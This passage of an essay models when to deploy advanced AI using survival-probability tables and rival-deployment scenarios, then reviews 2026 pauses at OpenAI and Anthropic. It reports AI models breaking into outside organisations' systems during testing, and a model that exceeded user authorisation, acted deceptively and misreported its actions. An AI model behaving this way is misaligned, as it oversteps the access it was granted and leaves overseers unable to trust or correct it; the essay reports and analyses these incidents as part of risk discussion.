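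The main model exaggerates the harm of waiting by assuming that everyone has a constant 1 in 40 (2.5%) risk of dying each year, to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. Only about 0.75% of people actually die each year, because most people alive are young and will die decades from now. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also notes that the analysis leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk, which a complete judgement would have to include.

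### Waiting for a safer system

Suppose developers can deploy an advanced AI now with a 5% risk of irreversible catastrophe, or wait a year and reduce that risk to 4%. The background risk is 0.1% a year, and successful deployment ends it. Humanity's chance of survival is:

> deploy now: 95%
>
> wait a year: 0.999 × 0.96 = 95.9%

The survival rule favours waiting, and would do so as long as the year's delay cut the risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points.

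Some people now alive would also die of ordinary causes during the year of waiting. If deployment would have prevented all such deaths, the average person's chance of surviving falls to 95.9% × 0.9925, or 95.2%. Waiting is still slightly better than deploying immediately, but most of the gain is lost. People's interests also conflict. A healthy 20-year-old has a 95.8% chance of surviving if everyone waits, while someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year has only an 86.3% chance and would do much better with immediate deployment.

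The two groups' interests differ more when the delay is longer. In the next table, each year of work is assumed to remove a fifth of the remaining risk.

| Delay | Risk at deployment | Humanity survives | Average person alive today survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 year | 4.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% |
| 5 years | 1.6% | 97.9% | 94.3% |
| 10 years | 0.5% | 98.5% | 91.3% |
| 20 years | 0.06% | 98.0% | 84.3% |

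Humanity's chance of survival is highest if deployment waits about 11 years, when another year of work would remove less risk than the background risk adds. The average living person should want deployment after about one year. This calculation favors early deployment because it assumes that AI would end ordinary death immediately. New medicines take years to test and distribute, and a less capable AI might provide some of them without the same danger.

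### When a rival deploys anyway

One of Alexander's readers pointed out that a gambler can walk away from a casino, but a developer who refuses to deploy AI can't stop someone else from deploying it. Suppose a firm is considering waiting a year to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, and a rival might deploy immediately. Suppose also that humanity's survival depends only on the first deployment, because a successful system would prevent any later catastrophe. If the firm deploys now, humanity's chance of survival is 95.0%. The table shows the chance if the firm waits.

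| Chance that the rival deploys now | Rival's risk is 5% | Rival's risk is 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| 25% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 90% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 93.0% |

If a rival is equally careful, the benefit of refusing to deploy shrinks in proportion to the chance that the rival deploys anyway. When that chance is 90%, refusing improves the chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But waiting never does harm in this case, so two firms that agreed about the risks and cared only about humanity's survival would have no reason to race.

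If a more careless rival would deploy at a 7% risk, the firm should deploy first once there is more than about a 31% chance that the rival won't wait. Each firm has a commercial motive to believe that the other is the careless one. If both believe it, both may deploy at a 5% risk, even though it would have been safer for both to wait.

The argument for deploying first fails if the first deployment doesn't prevent the second. Suppose two firms each have a system with an independent 5% risk of causing human extinction. If both deploy, humanity's chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.3%, compared with 95% if only the rival does. Refusing to deploy therefore raises the chance of survival by almost 5 percentage points, even when the rival is certain to go ahead. A firm that says it has to deploy because others will should explain how its own system would stop the others' systems from causing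 a catastrophe.

### How far the risk estimates differ

The 5% in these examples comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. It was the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put that chance at 10% or more. In the forecasting tournament that Clancy used, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

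These figures cover different outcomes and periods, and none is an estimate for a particular system. They can still show how much the survival rule depends on the risk figure used. The table applies each figure to a single deployment and again assumes that a fifth of the remaining risk disappears each year, with a background risk of 0.1%. The 99% figure stands for near certainty.

| Starting risk | Survival if deployed now | Safest delay | Survival after that delay |
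|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 99.6% | none | 99.6% |
| 3% | 97.0% | 9 years | 98.7% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 11 years | 98.5% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 24 years | 97.2% |

Under the rule, someone who believes the superforecasters should deploy at once, and someone who believes the specialists should wait nine years. Raising the estimated risk from 5% to 99% only about doubles the safest delay, because steady progress removes most of even an enormous risk within a few decades.

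People disagree at least as much about whether progress would be steady. If waiting achieves nothing, the only options are to deploy or to refuse altogether. Over a century, the background risk leaves a 90.5% chance of survival, so the rule accepts any deployment risk below 9.5%. A large minority of the researchers surveyed gave estimates on the opposite side of that threshold from the median.

Averaging the estimates doesn't resolve the disagreement. Someone who gives the superforecasters a 90% chance of being right and Yudkowsky and Soares a 10% chance should put the risk at about 10%, and almost all of that comes from the view they think is probably wrong. So whether they should wait depends on whether safety research would help if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

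### What the companies did in 2026

AI companies publish thresholds, but these mostly describe what a model can do and which protections it then needs. Compton may have set a maximum chance of catastrophe, but these thresholds don't, so nobody can check them directly against the survival rule. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a model at OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity as one that could, with the right tools and access, find new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without human help.

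In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting on a threshold before the evidence is conclusive is sensible when mistakes are hard to undo. In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, but still released it. According to its safety overview, OpenAI had strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions and introduced checks of alignment (whether a system acts as people intend) that a model must pass before internal use. The threshold led to more precautions and some delay, but did not rule out deployment.

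OpenAI had other reasons for caution that summer. In July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. OpenAI says it then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It says it also held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. Days earlier, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

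KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into outside organisations during testing. None of these incidents came close to causing ruin, but they weaken the assumption that a company avoids the danger by not releasing a model. If a system can cause harm while its developers are still training or testing it, the risk begins before the company decides whether to deploy it.

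On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests. It sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking them, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. According to Mint, part of the trade-off in this case was that the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions.

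Those reasons concern reliability and honesty more than extinction. They would matter for survival in a much more powerful system, since people can't correct a model that misreports its own actions. But OpenAI did not say releasing this model might end humanity, and a company that cared only about its customers and reputation could have made the same decision.

In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had resembled a cap on risk, which a company must observe whatever its rivals do. But in September its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up (Amodei, 2026). Within hours, the four biggest AI laboratories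 had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Some of Amodei's reasons concern survival, such as losing control of AI systems and their use in bioterrorism, while others, such as economic disruption, do not. Amodei also says that not building AI would mean losing its benefits and might leave authoritarian powers to build it instead. The second outcome is another case of a rival deploying the technology, and whether it counts as ruin depends on how ruin is defined, as it did with the world government in *Against Maxipok*.

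On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic was moving dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Smaller research projects continued. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

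| Decision | Main reason given | Connection with survival |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (summer) | to strengthen containment and monitoring after the Hugging Face breach | indirect, through loss of control |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | the model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | weak for this model, stronger for more capable ones |
| Anthropic delays pre-training (November) | to meet a higher standard of alignment and security first | partly direct, since the standard is meant for more powerful models |

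In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the risk. This is a good reason to look for safer options before choosing, but some risk remains after every precaution, and someone still has to decide whether it is small enough. Amodei's answer is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what probability of disaster would lead it to that conclusion, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to stopping.

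*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it, and that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If it does encourage them, a firm's decision to compete raises the chance that its rival deploys early, a chance that the calculation for the two firms treated as fixed.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

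The earlier example supports his point about time. If a fifth of the remaining risk disappears each year, a six-week delay reduces a 5% risk only to about 4.9%, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 17 years. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work might speed this up, but even if half the remaining risk disappeared each year, reaching 0.1% would take between five and six years.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, according to UA.News. Such limits would make the gamble smaller instead of postponing it. They would work only if systems below the limit couldn't cause ruin and if developers could measure a system's abilities before it became dangerous.
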